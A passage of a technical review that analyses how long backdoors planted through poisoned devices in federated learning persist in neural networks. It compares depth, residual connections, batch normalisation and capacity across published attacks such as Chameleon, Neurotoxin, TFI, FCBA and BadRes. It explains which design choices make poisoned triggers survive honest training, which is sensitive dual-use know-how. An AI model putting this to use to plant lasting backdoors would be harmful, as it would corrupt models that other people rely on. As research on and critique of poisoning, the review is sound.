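| Anticipate | 283 | 5 | 355 |
| Chameleon | 1,106 | 208 | 567 |

A backdoor's lifespan at a 40% threshold is at least as long as at a 50% threshold. In the deeper ResNet, the baseline's lifespan therefore fell from at least 70 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's from at least 40 to 7, whichever trigger the attacker used. Both fell by more than 80%, so the decline doesn't depend on the label.

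The effect of depth on the lifespan of Chameleon's backdoors seems to vary with the backdoor. In the deeper network, the lifespan roughly halved for striped walls but probably rose for racing stripes, from a little over 208 rounds to 567. The paper doesn't report the ResNet18 lifespan at the 40% threshold, which is needed to confirm that increase.

The striped-wall reading is more likely, because the text and the caption agree and the text compares the two networks on that trigger. But the text contains at least one other discrepancy of this kind. It gives Chameleon's racing-stripes lifespan in ResNet18 as 264 rounds, while the appendix gives 208 and lists 264 for green cars. The same sentence gives 70 rounds for the best competing attack, which matches the racing-stripes row. Someone may have copied a number from the wrong row, or two of Chameleon's entries in the table may be swapped.

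These figures and labels come from the May 2023 revision of Dai and Li's preprint. The version they published that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning has the same abstract, but its tables may differ.

### The exception with racing stripes

In a separate experiment, Dai and Li used Chameleon to plant the racing-stripes backdoor in both ResNets, and it lasted longer in ResNet34. They plotted the two curves but did not state the lifespans in the text. If the appendix table is labeled correctly, the 567-round lifespan in ResNet34 is for this backdoor.

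They attribute this to deeper networks being better at separating the poisoned images from ordinary cars and grouping them with birds. They expect this ability to matter when the trigger varies from image to image. Racing stripes appear in different places and colours, whereas the striped walls look much the same in every photograph.

If better separation were the only effect of depth, backdoors should last longer in deeper networks, but in most of the comparisons they were shorter-lived. The condition about varied triggers resolves part of this conflict. ResNet18 may already distinguish cars in front of striped walls from other cars, in which case a deeper network could improve the separation only slightly. That would explain why the striped-wall backdoor didn't last longer in a deeper network, but not why its lifespan halved.

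Explaining the halving requires a second effect that shortens lifespans in deeper networks. For example, honest training might make larger changes to the weights that the backdoor uses. The outcome would then depend on which effect is larger for a given trigger. This explanation is plausible, but it fits a rise or a fall in lifespan equally well unless someone measures the two effects separately.

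The baseline's backdoor lost most of its lifespan in ResNet34 under either reading of the label, which counts against the idea that depth improves the separation automatically. Although the baseline doesn't train the embeddings directly, it would benefit if deeper networks separated the images on their own. Depth might still help an attacker who trains the embeddings to separate, as Chameleon's does.

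Comparing embeddings from the two networks would test Dai and Li's claim directly. One could measure the poisoned cars' average similarity to ordinary cars and to birds in the round when the attacker leaves. If they are right, the cars with racing stripes should be less similar to other cars in ResNet34 than in ResNet18, while the similarity for the striped-wall cars should be about the same in both. Repeating the measurement every few rounds would show whether honest training closes the gap faster in the deeper network. The paper's only plot of embeddings compares Chameleon with ordinary training, not networks of different depths.

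The attack's settings could also have produced the exception. With the racing-stripes trigger, Chameleon's backdoor lasted longest when β, the extra weight on images with the target label, had an intermediate value of 4. The best value may differ between ResNet18 and ResNet34, and the Chameleon paper describes no separate tuning for the deeper network. A setting that happened to suit ResNet34 better could make depth appear to prolong the backdoor.

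### How far the differences exceed chance

Dai and Li report one lifespan for each combination of attack and network, and don't show how much it varies over repeated runs. Lifespan depends partly on chance, through which devices the server selects, how the data is divided and the network's initial weights. One late spike in backdoor accuracy can lengthen it considerably.

A rough idea of how unstable the numbers are comes from a test on CIFAR-100 with the bicycle trigger, which varied the Dirichlet parameter to change how the data was divided.

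| Attack | Lifespan at 0.2 | Lifespan at 0.5 | Lifespan at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 214 | 230 | 112 |
| Anticipate | 137 | 193 | 229 |
| Chameleon | 393 | 261 | 661 |

Changing the parameter changes the conditions, so the table doesn't measure chance alone. But the lifespans of Chameleon and Neurotoxin don't rise or fall steadily as the data become more uneven, which suggests that chance affects them. Neurotoxin's longest lifespan is about twice its shortest, and Chameleon's is 2.5 times its shortest.

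Given the variation in the table, Neurotoxin's fall from 530 to 489 rounds in the VGGs is too small to interpret. Chameleon's fall from 2,050 to 731 rounds is a factor of 2.8, only slightly more than that variation, although the true factor is larger if the VGG16 experiment ended too early. Anticipate's ninefold fall in the VGGs is harder to attribute to chance. The falls of the baseline and Neurotoxin in the ResNets are also harder to attribute to chance, since they are 17-fold and 32-fold if the striped-wall label is right and at least fivefold if it isn't.

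Testing only two depths per family also can't show the shape of the relationship between depth and lifespan. Lifespan might decline gradually with each layer, drop sharply beyond some depth, or rise and then fall. Tests on ResNets with 10, 18, 26 and 34 layers, each repeated several times, would distinguish these possibilities.

### What else changes with depth

Even a reliable difference between two depths might not be caused by depth, because ResNet34 and VGG19 also have more parameters than their shallower counterparts. If greater capacity helps a network retain a backdoor, depth alone would shorten backdoor lifespan more than the table suggests. Narrowing the deeper network until the parameter counts match would reduce this ambiguity, although the networks would then differ in width.

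Another possible cause is that Dai and Li began every attack at round 1,800, whatever the network. A deeper network that learns more slowly could still have been improving then, so honest devices would have kept sending large updates after the attacker left. Its backdoor would disappear sooner because the network was at an earlier stage of training. Dai and Li report main-task accuracies of about 92% when the attack began, but give no separate figure for ResNet34. Starting the attack at the same main-task accuracy in both networks, instead of the same round, would largely remove this problem.

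The backdoor may also be weaker in the deeper network when the attacker leaves. *EmInspector* (2024) provides some evidence from federated self-supervised learning, in which devices train a shared encoder on unlabeled images. With a fifth of the devices malicious and a single pixel pattern as the trigger, backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose fastest in ResNet18, more slowly in ResNet34, and most slowly in ResNet50. The encoders had trained for the same number of rounds before the attack, and the comparison applies to networks of similar ordinary accuracy. If backdoors also take longer to plant in deeper networks when the images have labels, an attack of the same length would leave a weaker backdoor in ResNet34 than in ResNet18.

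By contrast, Mirage, an attack introduced in *Infighting in the Dark* (2024), worked about equally well in shallower and deeper supervised networks. Three attackers who did not cooperate each planted a backdoor with a different target class and adjusted the trigger to the network. They attacked from round 2,000 to round 2,100, when training ended. On CIFAR-10, average backdoor accuracy at the end of training was 98.8% in ResNet18 and 99.6% in ResNet34, and 99.2% in VGG11 and 99.8% in VGG19. However, an attack that optimises its trigger may succeed where a fixed trigger would struggle.

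The Mirage figures were recorded just as the attack window closed, so they don't measure how long the backdoors would have lasted. Two backdoors with equally high accuracy at that point may also differ in robustness. Both could work on nearly every triggered image, but if one succeeds only by a narrow margin, a few honest updates might erase it. Recording how confidently each network gives the attacker's label, as well as how often, would help distinguish weak planting from fast erasure.

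### Later measurements

No later study appears to have measured backdoor lifespan at several depths of one network design. *Infighting in the Dark* tests persistence by continuing training to round 3,000, but only with its default ResNet18. In that test, Mirage and A3FL both stayed above 90% backdoor accuracy for about 900 rounds after the attack. Comparing depths with these attacks would require much longer runs, because two backdoors that both survive to the end would look equally durable.

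*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federated learning without a central server, also measures lifespan. But it tests each dataset on only one network, using ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs. A difference in lifespan between two networks could therefore come from the data rather than the architecture.

Lachnit and Karame compared backdoor lifespan in ResNet20, MobileNetV2 and a network they call VGG17, using the same dataset for all three. They used the FCBA attack, which splits a trigger among several malicious devices. With the honest devices' learning rate at 0.05, the longest lifespan the attacker could achieve was significantly greater in VGG17 than in the other two. VGG17 has the fewest layers of the three, while MobileNetV2 has more than fifty. Lachnit and Karame attribute the result to VGG17's greater capacity. Because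 the networks come from three different families, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth, but it shows that the number of layers alone is a poor guide to lifespan.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, approach the subject through the trigger's passage through the network. They state that in plain stacks of convolutional layers, a small change to the input often weakens from one layer to the next. To measure this, they calculate how strongly the output of each layer l responds to a perturbation δ of the image, written R_l(δ), and combine the responses into a score:

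SRS = Σ_l α_l R_l(δ)

The weights α_l reflect the importance assigned to each layer and are generally larger for deeper layers. A deeper network also adds more terms to the sum, so its score can be higher even if the response in each layer is no stronger. This makes it difficult to use the score to compare networks of different depths.

If triggers do weaken as they pass through a plain network, this might help explain why two of the three backdoors had much shorter lifespans in VGG19 than in VGG16. But a weaker signal should have affected all three attacks, because they used the same bicycle images, and Anticipate lost 89% of its lifespan while Neurotoxin lost only 8%. The score also measures how a network responds to a trigger at one moment, whereas lifespan depends on how quickly honest training changes that response.

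## What residual connections do to a backdoor

Residual connections could keep a trigger's signal from fading as it passes through a deep network, so several papers suggest that they may make networks more vulnerable to backdoors. However, the published experiments mostly measure how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, not how long it lasts. The few reported lifespans are longer in a network without residual connections.

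### How a signal travels through the layers

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. If a trigger changes the image by a small amount δ, a plain stack of L layers changes its output by approximately

J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_1 · δ

where J_l is the Jacobian of layer l. A residual block computes x + F(x), so its Jacobian is I + ∂F/∂x, where I is the identity matrix. With B blocks, the change in the output is approximately

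(I + ∂F_B/∂x) · … · (I + ∂F_1/∂x) · δ

Suppose the signal is a single number and each plain layer multiplies it by 0.8. After 16 layers, 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.03 of the signal is left. ResNet18 arranges 16 of its layers into eight blocks, each of which outputs x + F(x) for an input x. If F has a slope of 0.1 in each block, the block multiplies the signal by 1.1, and after eight blocks the signal is 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1 times its original size. Even with a slope of −0.1, 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 of the signal would remain.

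The example depends on the chosen slopes, since a plain layer with a slope of 1 would lose nothing. It also leaves out the rest of the image. A residual connection carries the car and the background forward along with the trigger, so the trigger doesn't necessarily stand out more from them.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived the corresponding result for training, in which gradients travel backwards from the error to the early layers. If E is the error, x_l the input to block l and x_L the input to a later block L, then

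∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l Σ F(x_i))

where the sum runs over the blocks from l to L − 1. Because of the 1, the gradient at the later block also reaches the earlier one directly, without passing through any weights. The derivation assumes that nothing alters the signal after each addition. Standard ResNets set negative values to zero at that point, and a few blocks change the size of the feature maps, so the equation holds only approximately for them.

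In very deep networks, this direct path is essential. Kaiming He and colleagues halved the signal on every residual connection of a 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks. The direct path then carried only 0.5⁵⁴ of the original signal, or practically nothing. The test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.6% to more than 20%, which they counted as a failure to train. Training also failed when they removed the connections altogether.

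The backward equation also gives a reason to doubt that residual connections preserve backdoors. Gradients from honest devices reach the early layers through the same direct path as the attacker's. If the backdoor depends on features in those layers, honest training on interferers can alter those features more quickly in a residual network. This is an inference from the equation, not an experimental result. Neither equation gives the direction in which honest gradients move the weights that the backdoor uses, so the equations don't show which effect is larger.

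### A score for structural compatibility

Wang and colleagues, whose structural responsiveness score (SRS) adds up the layers' responses to a change in the image, provide the most explicit attempt to relate architecture to federated backdoors. They define the response of layer l as

R_l(δ) = ‖∂f⁽ˡ⁾(x + δ)/∂δ‖₂

where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the layer's output. Their attack, TFI, uses a fractal trigger, a faint pattern that repeats at several scales and spreads over many spatial frequencies. A second score, the structural compatibility coefficient (SCC), compares a network's sensitivity to this trigger with its sensitivity to a conventional fixed one:

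SCC(f) = SRS(f, δ_fractal) / SRS(f, δ_static)

A network with an SRS of 6 for the fractal trigger and 4 for the fixed one has an SCC of 6/4, or 1.5. Depth affects this ratio less than it affects the SRS, because additional layers add terms to both sums.

The experiments simulated 100 devices, a tenth of which took part in each round, and used half of CIFAR-10. Across architectures, the correlation between SCC and backdoor accuracy was 0.91. TFI reached a backdoor accuracy of 85% in ResNet18 and DenseNet121 with a poisoning ratio (the poisoned share of training) of 5%. ViT-Base, a vision transformer, needed about 12%, and VGG16 also needed substantially more than 5%. The ordering was similar on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet50 in place of ResNet18.

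Wang and colleagues attribute this ordering to residual and dense connections, which provide multiple paths that supposedly make a network more vulnerable. But the vision transformer, the hardest network to attack, also has residual connections around both the attention step and the fully connected step of every block. Something else about transformers could outweigh the effect of these connections, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

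The correlation is also based on very few networks. The set-up lists four for CIFAR-10, and the results also mention shallow convolutional networks. For a correlation of 0.91, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.99 with five independent points and includes zero with four.

It is also unclear how much the SCC depends on architecture. In federated averaging, all devices train copies of one network, so a purely structural score should be the same for each. But TFI uses the SCC to choose which devices to attack from. Wang and colleagues explain that devices differ in their data and state of training. When they left out this step on ResNet18, backdoor accuracy fell from 89.2% to 68.3%. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the score evidently reflects other things that matter to the attack.

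The method for estimating the scores adds to the doubt. The SRS is defined as a measure of how layer outputs respond to the image, but the estimate measures how much the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights grows when the image contains the trigger. A network could score high on one measure and low on the other. The server also sends out the test images for the estimate, although the attacker is supposed to control only devices.

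None of these experiments measures the backdoor after the attacker leaves. The "retention" the paper reports is the share of backdoor accuracy that remains under a defence. For example, when the server added moderate random noise, backdoor accuracy in ResNet18 fell from 89.2% to 58.7%, a retention of 65.8%. A backdoor with high retention could still disappear within a few rounds once the attacker leaves.

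The paper's conclusion describes a different attack, FDBA, which builds its triggers from image edges and noise and reportedly achieves 94.5% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10. The conclusion mentions neither fractal triggers nor the two scores. The mismatch suggests careless preparation and is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the figures.

### ResNet18 and VGG16

Dai and Li measured backdoor lifespans in a residual and a plain network under largely matching conditions. The attacker planted the CIFAR-100 bicycle backdoor in both networks over 150 rounds. The table gives the lifespans at a 50% threshold. It includes VGG19 because its depth is closer to ResNet18's.

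| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Ratio of VGG16 to ResNet18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 661 | 2,050 | 3.1 | 731 |
| Anticipate | 229 | 237 | 1.03 | 26 |
| Neurotoxin | 112 | 530 | 4.7 | 489 |

All three backdoors lasted at least as long in VGG16 as in ResNet18. Chameleon's and Neurotoxin's lasted several times longer in VGG16, while Anticipate's lasted almost equally long in both. If residual connections strongly favoured persistence, the backdoors should have lasted longer in ResNet18, unless other differences between the networks concealed the effect.

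The results for VGG19 are less consistent. Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted more than four times as long as in ResNet18, but Chameleon's lasted only slightly longer and Anticipate's disappeared almost nine times as fast. A backdoor therefore isn't guaranteed to last long in a network without residual connections either.

Some of the ResNet18 values may be unusually low or high, since they changed considerably when Dai and Li divided the data among devices less evenly. Neurotoxin's longest lifespan in those tests was 230 rounds, so its 530 rounds in VGG16 are only 2.3 times as long. Chameleon's lifespans were shorter in those tests, which would widen its gap to VGG16.

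ResNet18 and VGG16 also differ in much more than residual connections. VGG16 has more parameters, and ResNet18 uses global average pooling, which greatly increased forgetting in the continual-learning experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues. ResNet18 also normalises the output of every convolution, whereas the original VGG design does not. Many later versions of VGG do, but Dai and Li don't specify which version they used.

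Norm clipping is another possible cause. The clipping bound was set to the largest value that didn't disturb training, and this value may differ between networks. A bound that is looser relative to the size of honest updates would let the attacker plant a stronger backdoor.

Lachnit and Karame found that backdoors had a long lifespan in VGG17, the only one of their three networks without residual connections. This also suggests that residual connections make backdoors less persistent. But VGG17 has 20 million parameters, almost six times as many as MobileNetV2 and more than seventy times as many as ResNet20, so its size could easily account for the result.

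### Why easier planting need not mean longer survival

Faster learning helps the attacker only during the attack window, and only until the backdoor works on nearly every triggered image, but it helps honest devices for as long as training continues. A network that learns everything faster may therefore both acquire and lose a backdoor sooner.

Suppose that each attack round on a plain network closes 2% of the gap between current and perfect backdoor accuracy. After 150 rounds, backdoor accuracy is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%. If each honest round then removes 0.1% of the remaining backdoor accuracy, it falls to 50% after about 640 rounds. If residual connections doubled both rates, backdoor accuracy would reach almost 100% by the end of the attack but fall to 50% after only about 345 honest rounds. The residual network would therefore look more vulnerable than the plain one in an experiment that stopped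 when the attacker left, but less vulnerable in one that measured how long the backdoor lasted.

Residual connections may not change the two rates by the same factor. If they helped the attacker but hardly affected honest training, the backdoor would last slightly longer because it would start from a higher level. In this example, that level could rise from 95% to at most 100%, which would make the backdoor last about 50 rounds longer. A change in the rate of erasure has a much larger effect.

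Continual learning shows a similar contrast between fast learning and good retention. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a plain convolutional network and a ten-layer residual one, each with about 0.3 million parameters, on CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks. The residual network averaged 84.5% accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, compared with 74.1% for the plain one. But the residual network later forgot more, losing an average of 36.5 percentage points of accuracy against 12.6 for the plain one. On ImageNet divided into ten tasks, ResNet50 also learned better than a plain network of similar size (83.3% against 70.1%) and forgot more (19.0 points against 3.9).

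Adding residual connections to a plain network barely changed forgetting, so the difference between the two families may come from pooling or width. Differences between ResNets and VGGs in federated learning could likewise be wrongly attributed to residual connections.

### Experiments on the shortcut hypothesis

The shortcut hypothesis is that a residual connection gives the trigger an easy route to the attacker's label. *EmInspector* uses this hypothesis to explain why its attack on federated self-supervised learning was less successful in VGG19 than in three ResNets. The attackers trained the shared encoder to give triggered images embeddings similar to those of truck images, so that a classifier added later would label them as trucks.

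| Network | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 70.4% | 96.9% |
| ResNet34 | 67.7% | 85.1% |
| ResNet50 | 68.7% | 88.9% |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | 46.9% | 44.0% |

VGG19, the only network without residual connections, had by far the lowest backdoor accuracy. But its main-task accuracy was also lower, by more than 20 percentage points. An encoder that has trouble recognising trucks probably also has trouble learning that triggered images should resemble trucks. VGG19 may have needed more training before the attack than the ResNets. Comparing the networks at equal main-task accuracy would have been more informative.

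In supervised federated training, plain networks aren't generally harder to backdoor, since the Mirage attack worked about as well in VGGs as in ResNets.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, tested residual connections more directly, in ordinary training on a single machine. They multiplied the signal on every residual connection of a ResNet18 by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

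z_i = f(z_(i−1)) + γ · z_(i−1)

Here z_i is the output of block i, and f is the block's convolutional part. With γ = 0.5, for example, eight blocks would reduce the direct signal to 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4% of its strength. When Yang and colleagues trained the network on poisoned CIFAR-10 images with a small γ, neither backdoor accuracy nor main-task accuracy changed much. An attacker therefore doesn't need a strong direct path to plant a backdoor in a network of this depth. Yang and colleagues also note that existing attacks work on VGG networks.

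By contrast, weakening connections in a network that had already learned the backdoor could reduce backdoor accuracy faster than main-task accuracy, especially when they weakened certain blocks in the middle of the network. They then removed the connection in the most sensitive location entirely and tested four attacks: BadNets adds a small patch, Blended mixes the trigger faintly into the image, the label-consistent attack keeps the poisoned images' labels correct, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the removal.

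| Attack | CIFAR-10, main task | CIFAR-10, backdoor | Traffic signs, main task | Traffic signs, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.0% → 14.3% | 97.0% → 0% | 98.3% → 97.6% | 95.4% → 0.7% |
| Blended | 90.9% → 21.6% | 83.1% → 0% | 98.7% → 88.0% | 87.5% → 25.1% |
| Label-consistent | 92.2% → 18.7% | 100% → 0% | 96.8% → 88.4% | 66.4% → 6.4% |
| WaNet | 91.5% → 12.8% | 96.8% → 0% | 96.4% → 22.4% | 77.5% → 0% |

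On CIFAR-10, the removal left the network almost unable to classify anything, so the loss of the backdoor isn't surprising. The BadNets result on traffic signs is much stronger evidence for a shortcut, because the backdoor almost disappeared while main-task accuracy fell by less than one point.

These results are consistent with the training experiment. Cutting a residual connection breaks the backdoor if the network came to rely on that connection during training, but a network trained with weak residual connections from the start can learn the same backdoor through its convolutional layers.

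Retraining on clean images afterwards roughly resembles honest training. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues retrained the sensitive layer for ten passes over a tenth of the usual number of images. When they first cut the layer's residual connection, backdoor accuracy was 0.3% and main-task accuracy recovered to 89.1%. When they left the connection in place, backdoor accuracy remained at 96.7%, or 96.3% if they retrained all layers. The intact connection may have protected the backdoor, but cutting it also forced the layer to relearn much of its function from clean images. Damaging another part of the network to the same degree and retraining it would help tell these explanations apart.

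He, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *BadRes*, modified a residual connection to strengthen a backdoor. Their attacker supplies the finished model and can change its architecture. In one layer of a vision transformer, the attacker replaces x + F(x) with

F(x) − αx

where α is usually 0.5, and then trains the network on data of which a tenth is poisoned. Averaged over four image datasets, backdoor accuracy was 98.1%, compared with 91.6% for BadNets on the unmodified transformer. The location of the modified layer mattered too. Backdoor accuracy was close to 100% when the attacker changed one of the earlier layers, but on ImageNet images it fell below 60% when the attacker changed the last one.

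The paper also reports how well each backdoor persisted through further training on clean images from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. BadRes still worked on more than 90% of triggered images afterward, while BadNets fell to around 40% and Blended to about 20%. The unmodified transformers had all their ordinary residual connections, which evidently didn't prevent BadNets and Blended from fading.

To find out which path carries the trigger, He, Chen and colleagues also tried x − βF(x), which keeps the input intact and subtracts the layer's output. Backdoor accuracy on ImageNet was still 75% to 81%, and they concluded that the residual path preserves the trigger. But main-task accuracy was only 17% to 34%, so the network barely worked. They did not test a network without residual connections. In federated learning, the server determines the architecture, so an attacker who controls only some devices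 cannot change the sign of a connection in the global model.

### Batch normalisation

Most ResNets contain batch normalisation, which could affect a backdoor independently of the residual connections. For each channel of a convolutional layer's output, it computes

a · (x − μ) / σ + b

During training, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. The network also keeps running averages of both to use later on new images, and it learns the scale a and the shift b like other weights.

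These statistics can change a trigger's signal even if the learned weights stay the same. Suppose the trigger raises a channel to 5. If the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the normalised value is 2. If the mean then rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 3, the normalised value falls to 1. After the attacker leaves, new statistics come only from honest devices, and the resulting shift could weaken or strengthen the signal. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) describes a related problem with ordinary tasks, where the statistics become biased towards the current task and performance on earlier ones suffers.

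An attacker's statistics can differ greatly from those of honest devices, especially if every image on the malicious device contains the trigger. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) proposes BNGuard, a defence that uses these differences to identify malicious updates.

The attackers in *EmInspector* freeze the normalisation layers during their own training. On CIFAR-10, this made the backdoor faster to plant and more persistent. The paper suggests that without freezing, information leaks between the images in a batch, which lets the network find a deceptively easy solution. Freezing may also help because the attacker then trains the backdoor with nearly the same statistics that the global model will use later. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

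Normalisation also matters when devices share only part of the model. In the FedBN method, each device keeps its own batch normalisation layers and shares all other weights. *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) found that this made models much more robust to backdoors than sharing everything. It suggests that the shared layers may still contain the backdoor, but that a device's own normalisation prevents the trigger from activating the relevant neurons. These experiments measure whether a backdoor spreads to other devices' models, not how long it lasts in one global model.

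The effect of normalisation makes ResNet18 results harder to compare across papers. Wen and colleagues used a ResNet18 with a batch-independent alternative to batch normalisation, so it may lose the same backdoor at a different speed from a standard ResNet18. In *EmInspector*, VGG19 also had batch normalisation, so the presence or absence of batch normalisation cannot explain the low backdoor accuracy there.

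No published federated experiment appears to have measured how long a backdoor lasts in one network with and without residual connections. The 18-layer pair from the original ResNet paper by He and colleagues would suit this test, because the two networks were about equally accurate and the plain one avoids the training failures of much deeper plain networks. Testing both versions with batch normalisation and with a batch-independent alternative would require only four networks. Each backdoor would need the same accuracy when the attacker leaves, and the experiment would have to be repeated several times to distinguish an effect of architecture from chance.

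## Whether larger models hold backdoors longer

A network with more parameters than its main task needs could store a backdoor in the spare ones, where training by honest clients would rarely disturb it. This capacity hypothesis predicts that backdoors last longer in larger networks. One comparison in federated learning is consistent with this, but its networks differ in more than size. Most other experiments on capacity measure only how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor.

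Spare capacity might protect a backdoor. Suppose a layer has three inputs, which are (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) for ordinary images and (1, 0, 1) for a poisoned image. The attacker can then put the whole backdoor into the weight on the third input. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, and the third input is zero for every ordinary image, so honest training does not change this weight. In a layer with only two inputs, the backdoor would have to use weights that ordinary images also use.

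In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues prove a related result about planting. Their attacker changes one layer of a fully connected network so that its output stays the same for ordinary examples and changes only for backdoored ones. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the layer's inputs for all the examples. If the rows are linearly independent and each weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, such a change exists and satisfies

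‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε √m / ρ

where W and W′ are the layer's weights before and after the change, m is the number of backdoored examples and ρ is the smallest singular value of X. The remaining term, ε, is the size of the input perturbation that would make the unmodified network give the attacker's label. With ε = 0.1, m = 100 and ρ = 5, a change of at most 0.2 is enough.

The independence condition requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the final layer of the paper's CIFAR-10 network has 512 inputs, so the theorem assumes far more capacity than the experiments had. The theorem also doesn't guarantee persistence, because honest training changes the earlier layers too, and ordinary images may then start to activate the input that the backdoor relies on.

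### Thin and wide networks

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested, without evidence, that spare capacity helps an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 by changing the width of two networks. One was VGG-9, a plain nine-layer image classifier without batch normalisation. They multiplied the width of its convolutional layers by 0.5, 1 or 2, giving about 2.3, 9.2 or 36.9 million parameters. They simulated 200 devices, ten of which took part in each round. In every tenth round, one of the ten was an attacker with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks.

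The other network classified tweets as positive or negative. It was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text word by word. It represented each word by an embedding, a list of D numbers, and kept a running summary of the same size. Wang and colleagues tried four values of D. With their vocabulary of 135,071 words and two recurrent layers, the parameter counts are roughly as follows.

| D | Word embeddings | Recurrent layers |
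|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 million | 0.01 million |
| 50 | 6.8 million | 0.04 million |
| 100 | 13.5 million | 0.16 million |
| 200 | 27.0 million | 0.64 million |

The backdoor was easier to plant in the wide VGG-9 than in the thin one. In the text model, it was easy to plant when D was 100 or more and harder at smaller sizes. The smaller models were also less accurate on the main task. The paper plots these results as curves and does not state the accuracies.

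The total parameter count is a poor measure of capacity in the text model because almost all of the parameters are word embeddings, and a tweet uses only the embeddings of its own words. Between the smallest and largest models, the recurrent layers, which process every tweet, grew about 62-fold, while the total grew only eightfold. The attacker labelled positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. If the director's name has its own embeddings, devices whose tweets never include the name compute no gradient for those embeddings, so part of the backdoor could be stored there at any value of D.

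Neither test measured lifespan, because the attacker returned every tenth round until training ended. The curves do depend on forgetting, since nine honest rounds separate one attack from the next, but they don't separate it from learning. Suppose each attack closes a share a of the gap between current and perfect backdoor accuracy, and a share r of backdoor accuracy survives the nine honest rounds. Accuracy just after an attack then settles at

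a / (1 − r(1 − a))

With a = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the level is 83%. If the network forgets faster, so that r = 0.5, the level drops to 67%. If it instead learns more slowly, with a = 0.25 and r = 0.8, the level drops to 63%. The thin network's curve could therefore be lower because it learns the backdoor more slowly, forgets it faster, or both.

### ResNet20, MobileNetV2 and VGG17

Lachnit and Karame measured backdoor lifespan in ResNet20 (0.27 million parameters), MobileNetV2 (3.5 million) and VGG17 (20 million). They attacked all three with FCBA, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Traditional Threats*. This attack divides a pixel pattern into parts and trains malicious devices on different combinations of them, so that the global model learns the whole pattern from overlapping pieces. Four parts give 2⁴ − 2 = 14 combinations, excluding the empty one and the complete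 pattern. Lachnit and Karame had only ten malicious devices, so each active one picked a combination at random.

The researchers tried several learning rates for the attacker and plotted the longest backdoor lifespan for each network. When honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05, the backdoor lasted much longer in VGG17 than in the other networks, and accuracy figures in the text indicate the size of the gap. Raising the honest clients' rate from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced VGG17's highest average backdoor accuracy after the attack by 48.2 percentage points, so it must have been at least 48.2% at the lower rate. In ResNet20, the same average never exceeded 18% with FCBA. Both averages cover thousands of rounds after the attacker left.

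Lachnit and Karame's explanation is that VGG17 has the capacity to learn the main task and the backdoor together more easily, so it forgets the backdoor more slowly. But VGG17 also lacks the other two networks' residual connections, and that difference could be the cause instead.

Capacity alone does not easily explain the result for MobileNetV2. Its highest average backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by only 5.4 points when the honest learning rate rose. If it fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes, it had started at only about 15%. In that case, MobileNetV2 showed no clear gain in persistence over ResNet20 despite having 13 times as many parameters, yet VGG17 showed a large gain over MobileNetV2 with less than six times as many. Capacity might matter only above some threshold, but three networks are too few to find one.

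When honest clients used a learning rate of 0.5, the backdoor's lifespan in VGG17 was zero whatever learning rate the attacker chose. The network had as many parameters as before, so spare capacity evidently doesn't protect a backdoor against large enough honest updates. This suggests another explanation for the result at 0.05. The same learning rate can change one network more than another, and 0.05 may have changed VGG17 less than the other two. The comparison would be fairer if each network used a learning rate that gave similar progress on the main task.

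Failed training runs probably don't explain the long lifespan. Some networks collapsed to about 10% main-task accuracy when the attacker's learning rate was very high, and a collapsed network that gave every image the attacker's label would appear to have a perfect backdoor. But in the collapsed runs that Lachnit and Karame list for another attack, DarkFed, backdoor accuracy afterwards averaged 0%.

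### Width, depth and parameter count

In Dai and Li's experiments, most backdoors disappeared sooner from the deeper network in a family, even though it had more parameters. This is compatible with backdoors lasting long in VGG17 if width and depth affect persistence differently. A larger network can be wider, deeper or both. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of parameters in a convolutional network, while doubling the number of equally wide layers doubles it.

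| Change of network | Parameters | Layers | Width | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin VGG-9 to wide VGG-9 | × 16 | same | × 4 | easier to plant, lifespan not measured |
| ResNet18 to ResNet34 | × 1.9 | more | same | mostly shorter lifespan |
| VGG16 to VGG19 | × 1.4 | more | same | shorter lifespan |
| ResNet20 to VGG17 | × 74 | fewer | greater | longer lifespan |

All four rows are consistent with width helping a backdoor and depth harming it. But in the only row with a longer lifespan, the network family also changes, and the only row that isolates width includes no lifespans.

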